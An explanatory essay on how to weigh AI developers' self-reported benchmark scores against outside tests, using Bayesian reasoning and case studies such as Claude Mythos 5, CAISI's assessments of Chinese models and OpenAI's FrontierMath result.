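# Verifying AI capability claims when the primary evidence is withheld, blocked, changed or self-reported

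## What a capability claim contains and how to weigh a report of it

A capability claim is a statement that a named AI system achieves a stated result on a stated task under stated conditions. Most capability claims are scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that testers give to many systems to compare them. Buyers use these scores to choose products, and forecasters use them to judge how fast the field is moving. A system's developer usually publishes its scores first, and these results are self-reports. In an outside test, someone other than the developer runs the system and obtains the result. Outside tests tend to come later and cover fewer tasks, and some systems never get one, so readers often have to decide how far to believe a score that only the developer has measured.

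In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos 5 scored 64.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-vetted questions across mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. The score means very little by itself, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the model, contains most of what a reader needs to interpret it. Anthropic announced newer models on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), but the June release is still a good example because several outside testers recorded what happened when they tried to measure the model.

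### The parts of a score

Developers save many versions of a model during training, called checkpoints. A score applies only to the checkpoint tested, which may differ from the version on sale. Anthropic generally tested the final checkpoint, but its comparison figures for an older model on one programming benchmark came from a near-final one.

A model's score also depends on the product built around the checkpoint. Mythos 5 went only to vetted partners, while the public got Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) plus filters that block questions on subjects such as biology and hacking. A tester can let a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer the blocked questions or can count them as failures. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, this choice changed the score by almost 38 points. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026),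 the results page of a company that runs its own tests, reports a score of 93.18% with Opus 4.8 answering the blocked questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that counting refusals as failures lowered the score to 55.56% and moved the model from second place to 94th. Both scores are correct, but the first describes what a customer gets with the fallback switched on, and the second describes Fable 5 alone.

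The software around a model during a test is the harness, which sets its tools, memory and number of attempts. Mythos 5 scored its 64.5% with a harness that let it search the web, open pages, run code and use up to a million tokens (word fragments) per question. Without tools it scored 59.0%. Harnesses make a large difference on tasks that take many steps. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that changing only the harness shifts scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. Anthropic changed its harness on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work, because the old one ran into 2.7 times as many timeouts at one setting. The change may well have made the scores more accurate, but they aren't comparable with the scores Anthropic had published before.

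Reasoning effort, the setting that controls how long a model works before it answers, is another condition that can affect a score. On the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, Mythos 5 scored 98.3% at low effort and 99.8% at the highest setting tried, where it used more than twice as many tokens per attempt. More effort does not always help. Two days after publishing its report, Anthropic corrected the effort setting at which Fable 5 had done best on one business simulation from "max" to "high".

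A capability claim also depends on the number of attempts. Testers write pass@1 for the share of tasks a model solves on a single try, and pass@4 for the share it solves at least once in four. A stricter measure counts only the tasks it solves on every try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models easy questions in families of four related prompts. The best five got 96% to 98% on single tries, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently over repeated tries and related prompts. A drop of about that size is to be expected, because a model that gets each of four independent tries right 97% of the time gets all four right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴).

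Every score also has some chance error. Its typical size, the standard error, is roughly √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for a score *p* on *n* questions. This is 1.7 points for a score of 94% on GPQA Diamond and about 1 point for 64.5% on the much longer Humanity's Last Exam. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Mythos Preview, had scored 64.7% on the same exam with tools, and chance could easily produce that 0.2-point difference. Epoch AI found that one open model's score on GPQA Diamond ranged from 74% to 80% as the prompt wording and sampling settings varied, and could not distinguish even that spread from chance.

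Two testers who name the same benchmark may not have run the same test. Anthropic left out 34 of the 200 tasks in ProgramBench, where a model must rebuild a program from its compiled form, because the original programs failed too many of the hidden checks. OpenAI once ran 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of trouble with its infrastructure. A model with web access could find the answers to Humanity's Last Exam online, so Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the exam and counted as wrong any answer the model had evidently looked up on such a site. Another language model, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6, graded the answers. Grading with a model is common, but the choice of model can change the result.

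Finally, a score needs a date, because a model can change while keeping its name. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 — System Card*, a page of a software vendor's documentation, records that Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 on 12 June, three days after launch, following a US export-control directive. The model returned under the same name with an additional cybersecurity filter. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports a launch score of 65.5%, give or take 6.2 points, on APEX-SWE, the company's own benchmark of software work. After the return, the score was 54.8%. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that nearly all of the loss was on debugging tasks, where the score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%, while the score on a separate benchmark of professional office work hardly moved. The new filter explains this pattern much better than chance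 does.

Provenance is the recorded chain from a figure back to who measured it, on what, when and how. The chain ends at a primary source, the document or data in which the people who produced a result first reported it. A page that repeats the result, such as a news report or a leaderboard that copies scores, is a secondary source. One document can be both. Anthropic's table is a primary source for Mythos 5's results but a secondary source for the 52.2% it lists for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on Humanity's Last Exam, which Anthropic copied from published results. The two numbers in that row therefore come from different testers and possibly different harnesses.

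Forecasters' money and reputations depend on these details. Suppose a question asks whether any model had passed 60% on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of June 2026. The answer depends on the resolution source, the page or dataset used to settle the question. It is yes if the source is Anthropic's result with tools, but no if it is Anthropic's result without tools or the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests, where Fable 5 scores 55.5%.

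### How much a report should move belief

Few readers can trace a claim's provenance to its end, and fewer could repeat the measurement. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) argued that knowledge normally works this way. In his view, a layperson who has no evidence for a proposition can still rationally believe it if they have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe it, even if they could not understand the expert's reasons. Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how a given number in it was produced.

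Hardwig attached two conditions that matter for capability claims. The first is that a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence, however long the chain is. The second is that a layman may reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has an interest in the outcome. Hardwig noted that this objection carries more weight for laymen than among peers, because peers can test the argument itself and detect a colleague's bias. A tester with access to Fable 5 can run the benchmark without considering Anthropic's motives, but a reader without access has to consider them.

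Bayes' rule turns this into arithmetic. Its odds form is:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a reader gives a claim a 30% chance before seeing any report, which is odds of 3 to 7. Suppose developers announce such a result in 90 of 100 cases where it is true and, because of error or favorably chosen test conditions, in 30 of 100 where it is false. The likelihood ratio is 90/30, or 3. Multiplying the original odds by 3 gives 9 to 7, a probability of 9/16, or about 56%. Counting cases gives the same result: of 1,000 such claims, the 300 true ones produce 270 announcements and the 700 false ones produce 210, so 270 of the 480 announcements are true.

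Hardwig would object to calling the announcement evidence. He held that when B relies on A's word for a proposition, B's reasons show only that A knows what he is talking about, and hearing of A's evidence does not strengthen the case for the proposition. On the Bayesian account, anything with a likelihood ratio other than 1 is evidence, which usually includes an announcement. The disagreement is partly about what "evidence" means. Hardwig's more durable point is that B's reasons depend on A's. If Anthropic's test logs turned out to be faulty, every belief that rested on them would lose its support.

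The conclusion depends as much on the starting figure, or prior, as on the report. With the same likelihood ratio of 3, a claim that began at 5% reaches only 14%, and one that began at 80% reaches 92%. Caution about surprising claims is therefore reasonable, but in this field a prior goes out of date quickly. Fable 5 scored 90.35% when Vals AI tested it on Vibe Code Bench, a coding benchmark on which no model had reached 20% six months earlier. A reader who based a prior on the old scores would have wrongly dismissed a claim of that result.

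A speaker's interest affects the denominator of the likelihood ratio, the probability of the report if the claim is false. A disinterested tester might report a high score in 90 of 100 cases where it is true and only 5 of 100 where it is false. That gives a ratio of 18, which raises the same 30% prior to 89%. A company with a product to sell has more ways to arrive at a false or fragile high score, none of which requires lying. It can try several harnesses and keep the best result, or choose which benchmarks to publish. The prospect of an outside check makes a false report less likely. Anthropic knew that outsiders would run Fable 5 within days, so inflating its score carried a risk of exposure that inflating the restricted Mythos 5's score did not.

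A company's interest in a result can also make its report more credible, if the result goes against that interest. Anthropic had reason to want Mythos 5 to beat the older Mythos Preview, yet it reported 64.5% for Mythos 5 and 64.7% for Mythos Preview. Companies seldom invent results that make a new product look no better than the last one. Similarly, the maintainer of Terminal-Bench 2.1 had measured GPT-5.5, a rival model, at 81%, and Anthropic published its own higher measurement of 83%, made with the same harness and effort setting.

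### Copies and second measurements

On 11 November 2026, *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 65 on an index that Artificial Analysis compiles from several benchmarks, and linked to that company's page. Eight days later, *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance* (Voss, 2026) gave the same score on the same index. Both articles report a single measurement, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

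Under Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio for a further report has to take the earlier one as given. It is the probability that the article would appear, given the announcement, if the claim is true, divided by the same probability if the claim is false. A writer who copies announcements is as likely to copy a false one as a true one, so the ratio is 1 and belief stays at 56% however many such articles appear. A reader who mistook ten copies for ten independent reports, each with a ratio of 3, would multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, and end up more than 99.99% sure because of a single press release. An article deserves some extra weight if its writer checked something, for example by asking an outside tester, and would have dropped the story had the check failed.

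The philosopher Alvin Goldman made the same point about experts in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The number of followers is not evidence that the guru is right, because they would agree either way. A follower's agreement adds weight only if the follower has some independent ability to notice when the guru is wrong.

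Copied scores can also be out of date. In the same November article, Voss named Claude Opus 4.7 as the leader on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, at 46.9%. Anthropic's June table already listed three of its models with higher scores, the highest at 59.0%.

A second measurement is much stronger evidence. Anthropic reported 95% for Fable 5 on SWE-bench Verified, and Vals AI ran the model and got 95.00%. Suppose an outside tester gets a result that close in 80 of 100 cases where the developer's figure is sound and in 10 of 100 where it is not. Such a match is then eight times as likely when the figure is sound, so it raises a 56% probability that the figure is sound to 91%. The two results were further apart on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where Anthropic reported 84.3% and Vals AI got 80.52%. They had used different effort settings, and about a fifth of the trials in Anthropic's runs had switched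 to Opus 4.8 partway through. Together, the two results support a claim of "a little over 80%" but not a more precise figure.

Whether a test is independent depends on which error is in question. Vals AI's run guards against a mistake in Anthropic's arithmetic or a harness tuned to raise the score, but not against a fault in the benchmark, since both parties used the same public problems. If solutions to those problems had leaked into the training data, both scores would be too high by a similar amount, and comparing them would not reveal the error.

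### Silence and missing evidence

Bayes' rule also applies to the absence of a report. Suppose a developer releases a model without mentioning a famous benchmark on which everyone expected a record. The developer would have kept quiet perhaps 10% of the time if the model had set the record, and perhaps 80% of the time if it had not. The likelihood ratio is 1/8, so a reader who had put the chance of a record at 50% should now put it at about 11%.

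A missing score suggests a bad result only if someone ran the test, would normally have published a good result, and had no separate reason to hold it back. For example, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known series of abstract reasoning tests, published no verified score for Fable 5. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days, and the foundation would not expose its private questions on those terms. It would have declined however capable the model was, so the missing score is no evidence either way. Anthropic has also announced that it plans to stop reporting GPQA Diamond, where top scores are now too close to the maximum to distinguish models, so the test's absence from a later report need not mean a bad result.

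Evidence can go missing in several ways, but each gap can be weighed by comparing how likely it is if the claim is true with how likely it is if the claim is false.

Some evidence stays private for good reason. RiemannBench, one of the mathematics tests in Anthropic's report, consists of 25 unpublished problems, because published problems tend to end up in training data. Other results depend on access that outsiders lack. Anthropic warned that nobody could reproduce its no-tools score on Humanity's Last Exam through the public service, because some questions take longer than the service's one-hour limit. Withholding counts against a claim mainly where the developer could have shown the evidence easily and safely. A developer who intends to publish later can meanwhile give readers a hash commitment, a short code that fixes the content of a document without revealing it. Readers can later use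 the code to confirm that nobody has changed the text, but not that the text was true.

A paywall is almost no evidence for or against a claim, because the publisher charges the same for true and false articles. Subscribers can also read the article and complain about its errors. Much the same is true when a site blocks automated programs or visitors from certain countries, because it does so regardless of what is on the page.

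Redaction, the removal of passages from a document before publication, is harder to judge because whoever makes the cuts knows what the passages contain. Readers can't tell whether a missing passage held a trade secret or an embarrassing result. Knowing the rule that governed the cuts helps, but it helps more if an outsider has read the whole text and can say whether the missing parts support the conclusion.

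When a published page changes, it matters whether the publisher disclosed the change. Two days after releasing its June report, Anthropic published a new version that opened with a list of changes, including corrections to three sets of figures that had said "Mythos" instead of "Fable". Anyone who copied a chart on the first day might have credited the wrong product. Open corrections like these are mildly reassuring about the remaining figures. A number changed without notice is a worse sign, and readers can usually detect the change only by checking a snapshot, a dated copy of the page in an archive.

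Deletion has the widest range of causes, including a retraction, a website redesign or a legal order. Testers could no longer use Fable 5 after it was withdrawn in June, but the withdrawal didn't cast doubt on any score. The report stayed online, though Bike4Mind still saved a copy in its own archive.

### Grading the source and the information

When experts disagree and a novice cannot rank them, Hardwig thought the novice must suspend belief or choose on grounds that are not rational. Goldman was more hopeful and listed five kinds of evidence a novice can use: the rival experts' arguments and how well they answer each other; the agreement of further experts; the judgement of people who assess experts, such as through credentials; signs of interest or bias; and track records. Goldman put most hope in track records. A novice who cannot follow the calculation of an eclipse can still see whether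 it happens on the predicted day. People can check a capability claim in a similar way once a model goes on sale, because thousands of them can then try it.

It helps to check whether testers actually disagree before choosing between them. Fable 5's scores of 93.18% and 55.56% on GPQA Diamond came from a single tester and measure different things, though they appear to conflict.

NATO forces still record judgements of this sort with the Admiralty code, which British naval intelligence developed around the time of the Second World War. It gives every report a letter and a number. The letter grades the source from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), with F for a source whose reliability nobody can judge. The number grades the information from 1 ("confirmed by other sources") to 5 ("improbable"), with 6 for information whose truth nobody can judge. Analysts assign the two grades separately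 because a report can be true or false however reliable its source is.

Anthropic's 95% for Fable 5 on SWE-bench Verified gets a 1 because an outside tester obtained the same figure. Its 64.5% for Mythos 5 on Humanity's Last Exam is closer to a 2 because it fits the neighbouring results but no outsider has confirmed it. Voss's statement that Opus 4.7 led that exam in November gets a 5, regardless of the website's letter grade. A reader who has never seen the site should give it an F rather than an E, because they have no evidence yet that it is unreliable.

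Bayes' rule brings out weaknesses in the code. "Confirmed by other sources" can lead people to count copies of one report as separate confirmations. The grades carry no probabilities, so two analysts can write the same B2 and mean different odds. The number already reflects everything else the analyst knows, so adding that background again counts it twice. The letter combines honesty and competence, and it may differ by subject, since a developer can be careful with multiple-choice science questions and careless with long programming tasks. For science questions, at least, there is a record to grade from. Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA scores for models from 2023 to 2025 with its own runs, and most matched closely.

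## How often lab figures agree with outside tests

Epoch AI compared published GPQA Diamond scores with results from its own runs for one model from each of eight developers. For each developer, it chose the strongest model it had also tested.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Gap | Epoch AI's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
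| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

Epoch AI then ran a z-test on each model, treating its own score as the true one and dividing the gap by the standard error. A gap of more than 1.96 standard errors in either direction would have counted as significant, because chance alone produces one that large only 5% of the time. The largest gaps, for Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large, were exactly one standard error, and chance produces a gap at least that large about 32% of the time. Epoch AI concluded that systematic over-estimation is rare. It also found no sign that developers had raised their scores by sampling many answers to each question and submitting the most common one.

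### What eight models can show

This test could only have caught large exaggerations. A gap has to reach 3.9 points to be significant when the standard error is 2 points, and 5.9 points when it is 3, so a developer that inflated its score by three points would usually have passed.

Six of the eight gaps are positive, and the average of all eight is about 0.7 points. Neither fact is remarkable, since a fair coin gives six or more heads in eight tosses about 14% of the time. But one of the eight figures isn't a self-report, because Mistral had published no GPQA result. Epoch AI instead used another tester's score that the company had endorsed, and that score produced the largest negative gap in the table. The seven self-reports average 1.1 points above Epoch AI's results. Their gaps are close together, giving a 95% interval of 0.2 to 2.1 points for the average. So self-reported scores are probably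 slightly but consistently higher than Epoch AI's, although seven models are very few to judge from.

Epoch AI's standard errors obscure this excess because they are a poor measure of the noise in the gap between two scores. The 2.6-point standard error for Gemini 2.5 Pro is almost exactly the chance error expected on 198 questions, so it mostly reflects luck in which questions are in the benchmark. The developer and Epoch AI used the same questions, so that luck moves both scores together and largely cancels out in the gap. If the standard errors did measure the noise in the gaps, all eight gaps would fall within one standard error only about 5% of the time. Comparing the two sets of answers question by question would be much more sensitive, but developers would have to publish their models' individual answers.

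A developer's score can be about a point too high without any dishonesty. The developer knows which prompt and settings suit its model, and an outside tester may lose a few answers to technical faults. The bigger limit on Epoch AI's conclusion is that it covers only one model per developer, on one short, public, multiple-choice test that outsiders were bound to repeat. Llama 4's GPQA score held up, for instance, but its entry on the Arena leaderboard did not, and OpenAI's first FrontierMath score for o3 was well above what Epoch AI later measured.

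### Larger gaps on other benchmarks

*Close, But How Close?* (Donahue, 2026) covers 194 cases in which a developer and an outside tester both reported a score for the same model on the same benchmark. Across 15 benchmarks, the developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average. SPAR, the research fellowship that hosts the project, gives a 95% interval of 3.5 to 6.6 points and reports no significant difference between American and Chinese developers.

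That average is well above what the GPQA table can account for, so most of the excess must come from other benchmarks or from pairs that were not quite alike, both of which are plausible. SPAR's methodology page, *How We Built This*, explains that language models matched the names of models and benchmarks across databases, and that a language model also judged whether test conditions were comparable when the databases did not record them. An audit of the method found 27 problems, including a bias towards the reasoning variants of models. The page also presents a pair with a gap of 0.2 points as typical of the average, which seems inconsistent with an average of 5.0. SPAR describes the distribution as skewed towards over-reporting, so perhaps most pairs agree closely and a minority with very large gaps raise the average. If so, looking for the conditions that produce the large gaps would help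 a reader more than doubting every score by five points.

A model's score can depend on how its prompt is worded. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for use in search, with many plausible wordings of their instructions. Most developers had reported a score above their model's median across those wordings. The study calls this prompt hacking but allows that it may not be deliberate, because a developer may simply report the result from the prompt that worked best during development.

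Developers can also report scores that are too low. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* reports that Anthropic measured its model Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21 on a subset of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had measured the same model at 0.51 on the same tasks. Anthropic's score for the newer Sonnet 3.7 was 0.24, an improvement only a tenth as large as the gap between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6. A company has less reason to get the most out of its model when a test measures dangerous abilities, because a low score makes the model look safer. On such tests, a reader who automatically adjusts self-reported scores downward would be correcting in the wrong direction.

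### The audit of 100,000 results

Most published results never get a second measurement. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) audited a public collection of 101,955 results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. In 96.5% of cases, the record lacked at least one setting that an outsider would need to rerun the test. The limit on output length was missing in 95.6% of cases, and the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, in 93.9%. For agentic benchmarks, on which a model works through many steps with tools, no record contained the evaluation plan or the limits on the run.

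Results that only the developer had reported made up 15.1% on agentic benchmarks, 12.5% on general ones and 0.8% on safety benchmarks. Most of the single-source results in the 98.2% therefore came from outside testers, such as leaderboards that run thousands of models. Self-reports were most common on agentic benchmarks, where the harness matters most.

The 96.5% figure needs similar caution. The collection draws on test logs, copied leaderboards and volunteers' contributions, and a setting that a developer disclosed in a footnote can easily be lost in copying. Anthropic's June report gave token limits for Humanity's Last Exam, but anyone who copied only the table of scores would have left them out. Still, where a developer and an outside tester had both reported on the same pair, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings and the testers' contained 16.6% of them on average.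 Copying losses may explain part of that difference, but 16.6% is still poor.

Reuel and colleagues also found 181 groups of results in which more than one organisation had reported the same metric for the same model. In 94 of them (51.9%), the scores differed by more than 5%. The share falls to 7.2% when the denominator is every pair with several reporters, probably because many of those reporters never published the same metric, so their scores could not be compared. The 5% threshold also makes no allowance for chance. If it means five points on a 100-point scale, two unbiased scores with independent standard errors of 3 points would differ by more than that about 24% of the time. Chance can therefore explain some of the disagreement, but hardly all of it.

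The audit's disagreement rate of about half is compatible with Epoch AI's finding that developers' scores hold up, because the two studies measured different things. Epoch AI compared developers' scores with those of a single careful tester, on famous models and a test where little apart from the prompt can vary. The audit compared scores from any organisations, including pairs of outside testers, on benchmarks of every kind, and counted gaps in both directions. Two honest groups can get very different scores for the same model. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Meta's older model LLaMA 65B, which scored 63.7 on the multiple-choice test MMLU with one harness and 48.8 with another.

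A self-reported GPQA Diamond score for a well-known model is probably right to within a couple of points. A self-reported score on an agentic benchmark may be reported just as honestly, but it measures the model in that developer's harness, and another tester could easily get a result ten points higher or lower.

Comparison tables with copied scores are especially prone to this problem. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, studied 40 technical reports for models with openly available weights and found that developers had rerun the rival models under a single setup for only 8 of them. Two language models read the reports, and a script checked only that the passages they quoted existed. Individual entries may therefore be wrong, but the pattern is too strong for such errors to change it much.

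### Standards for reporting a test

Several groups have tried to fix the record by listing what a report must contain. Every Eval Ever is a common file format with a public database behind it. By May 2026 contributors had filed more than 200,000 results, which had previously existed in 31 different formats. Each record describes one evaluation run in five blocks:

- **Source:** who ran the test, whether that was the developer or an independent party, and whether the contributor ran it or copied it from a paper or leaderboard.
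- **Model:** its exact name and the service or software through which the tester reached it.
- **Settings:** the temperature, number of samples and similar choices, with unknown ones marked as unknown.
- **Results:** the score, its uncertainty, the scale, and whether a high number is good or bad.
- **Individual answers:** an optional file of prompts, outputs and scores for each question.

The last block would allow the question-by-question comparison that Epoch AI could not make. The database also keeps conflicting results, so both LLaMA scores remain as valid records, with their different harnesses shown. Nobody can overwrite an accepted record, so contributors correct mistakes by adding a correction or retraction.

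Evaluation Cards is a layer on top of this database. It combines the test records with descriptions of the benchmarks and models, and shows four signals for each result: whether the settings needed to rerun the test are included, how complete the documentation is, who reported the result, and whether other scores for the same model differ. The minimum settings for an ordinary benchmark are the temperature and output limit. An agentic benchmark also needs the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. Even a complete card would not guarantee the same score, because the minimum leaves out the hardware and the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) is a separate proposal with a similar name. Its sample card for a small Qwen3 model gives no metric for six of the eleven capability scores.

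*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a checklist for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, designed after consulting 23 experts. Its 28 criteria cover the threat being tested, how the test was built and graded, how the testers drew out the model's abilities, the scores and their uncertainty, the results of humans or other baselines, and how the developer interpreted the results. A report should state the exact model version, the safety filters active during the test, the number of runs, and what result would have shown its conclusion to be wrong. If some of these details could help an attacker, the developer can give them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and print that body's statement in the report.

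*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the checklist to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria scored, 16 were met, fully or in part, by at least one report. No report met the other seven, which included giving a sample question and stating what would falsify the conclusion.

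In one of their cases, OpenAI tested o3 and its predecessor o1 on an early version of a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer, and both scored 59%. The test's makers later recommended a harder version, in which the model has to pick every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI said in its report that it had used the single-answer version, but readers had no way to tell that this version might be too easy to separate the two models. They could have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

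All of these standards are voluntary, and none guarantees that a score is accurate. Every Eval Ever accepts incomplete records because a strict rule would exclude most existing results, and Evaluation Cards displays gaps without penalising them. A developer could fill in every field and still have chosen, out of ten harnesses, the one that gave the highest score. But completed fields allow someone else to run the same test if they have access to the same model.

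### When outsiders cannot reach the model

Outsiders could not test Claude Fable 5 on every prompt, because its filters kept some from reaching it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that what happened to those prompts depended on how the tester had connected. Testers using the programming interface could choose to receive either a refusal or an answer from Claude Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's own apps, including the coding tool that some testers used as a harness, Opus 4.8 answered automatically. The switch appeared only in a separate log, so a tester who did not search that log would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's answers.

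Testers differed in how they scored the questions that Opus 4.8 answered in place of Fable 5. Artificial Analysis kept the substitute answers, about 8% of the tasks in its index, and published a blended score. Vals AI published scores both with and without them. Leaving them out lowered its overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%, because few of its tasks touched a forbidden subject. It lowered the GPQA Diamond score by almost 38 points, because Opus 4.8 had supplied about 75 of the roughly 185 correct answers. Neither GPQA score measures how Fable 5 would have done if it had been allowed to answer every question.

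Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, tried to recover that figure by separating the tasks Fable 5 had completed alone. The filters had intervened in about 35% of tasks, sometimes partway through. On the rest, Fable 5 passed 22.8%, compared with 23.8% for GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. This is the fairest comparison available, but it covers fewer tasks and leaves out certain subjects the filters had removed. A model that is unusually strong or weak in those subjects would look closer to average than it is.

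STREAM's criteria on model version and active filters would have captured most of this, but a record with only one field for the model's name would not, because two models produced the score.

Outsiders can test open models without the developer's permission, but few own enough hardware to run a large one, so many rent access from hosting companies. When Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts, every model's score varied with the host. Some hosts cut answers short or returned empty ones. One ignored the reasoning-effort setting, so a model performed the same at all three levels. The developer MiniMax reported a difference of 23 percentage points on one agentic benchmark between its own interface and the industry's standard one. These problems were worst for new models, for which readers most want outside results.

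Testers often find these faults by trying to reproduce the developer's score and adjusting their setup until they can. This is sensible engineering, but it makes the eventual agreement less independent than it looks, because the testers were aiming for the developer's figure. Debugging can't raise a score beyond what the model is capable of, so a match still shows that the published figure is attainable, though it is weaker evidence that the figure is typical.

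### The same score and a different conclusion

Governments can sometimes get access that private testers lack. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open Chinese model, on its own servers. CAISI (2026) first reproduced DeepSeek's published result on GPQA Diamond to check that it had set the model up correctly. DeepSeek's own table showed the model to be about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old, but CAISI judged it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old.

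The disagreement came from the choice of benchmarks. In CAISI's own runs, DeepSeek V4 matched or beat Opus 4.6 on three mathematics competitions and one science test, and trailed it by a point on GPQA Diamond. But it scored 44% to Opus 4.6's 60% on PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, and 46% to 63% on a non-public set of abstract puzzles. It also trailed by 14 points on hacking challenges.

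CAISI combined the benchmarks using item response theory, a method from exam design. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)). The method finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI presented the abilities on a scale where every additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of success. Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so Opus 4.6 should solve about three quarters of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving.

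A model that does well on public questions and badly on private ones may have seen the public ones in training. It may also be worse at long practical tasks, which would explain why it fell behind on the hacking challenges even though those came from a public platform. CAISI's results do not distinguish between these explanations, but the difference hardly matters to a buyer.

The pattern recurred in July with another Chinese model, GLM-5.2. Its developer, Z.ai, placed its coding ability roughly between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open model for coding and reproduced Z.ai's scores on GPQA Diamond and a mathematics competition. But on PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% against 60.7% for Opus 4.8, a gap of about three standard errors. CAISI also found that the model's scores on its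 mathematics benchmarks were 5% to 10% lower without a special prompt supplied by Z.ai. A tester who used a standard prompt would have reported an exaggeration of the size Donahue found, even though both the tester's and Z.ai's figures were accurate.

CAISI is an American agency that ranks Chinese models against American ones, so it has a stake in the results. It reduced the risk of bias by committing to its benchmarks before it saw the DeepSeek results. But the eight-month figure still depends on giving five subject areas equal weight, and outsiders cannot inspect PortBench. The GLM-5.2 comparison also used versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their external safety filters switched off. That is the right way to measure what the models can do, and it avoids the trouble that testers had with Fable 5, but the public cannot use those versions or repeat the test.

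## OpenAI's FrontierMath scores and the correction of the test itself

FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred original mathematics problems. Epoch AI announced it in November 2024, after more than 60 mathematicians had written problems for it, and keeps nearly all of the problems private. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the current results page for the hardest part of the test. A model submits each answer as a short Python program that returns a number, a formula or a similar object. Another program compares the returned object with the answer on file or checks that it meets the problem's conditions. Nobody grades the reasoning, so the accuracy of the scores depends on whether the answers on file are correct.

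On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new reasoning model o3 had solved 25.2% of the FrontierMath problems, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Four months later, Epoch AI tested the version of o3 released to the public, and it solved about 10%. By then it was also known that OpenAI had paid for the test and held most of the solutions. In June 2026, Epoch AI announced that 42% of the problems contained errors and issued a corrected version, on which models scored much higher.

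### OpenAI's role in the test

The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI's involvement became public only on the day o3 was announced, when Epoch AI added a one-sentence acknowledgement to its paper. Epoch AI's contract had not allowed it to name OpenAI sooner, and many of the mathematicians had not known who was paying for their work. A month later, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the solutions of all but 50. It would see only the wording of those 50, so that Epoch AI could test models on problems whose solutions no developer had. Epoch AI was still finishing this held-out set in January 2025, so nobody could have used it to check o3's December score.

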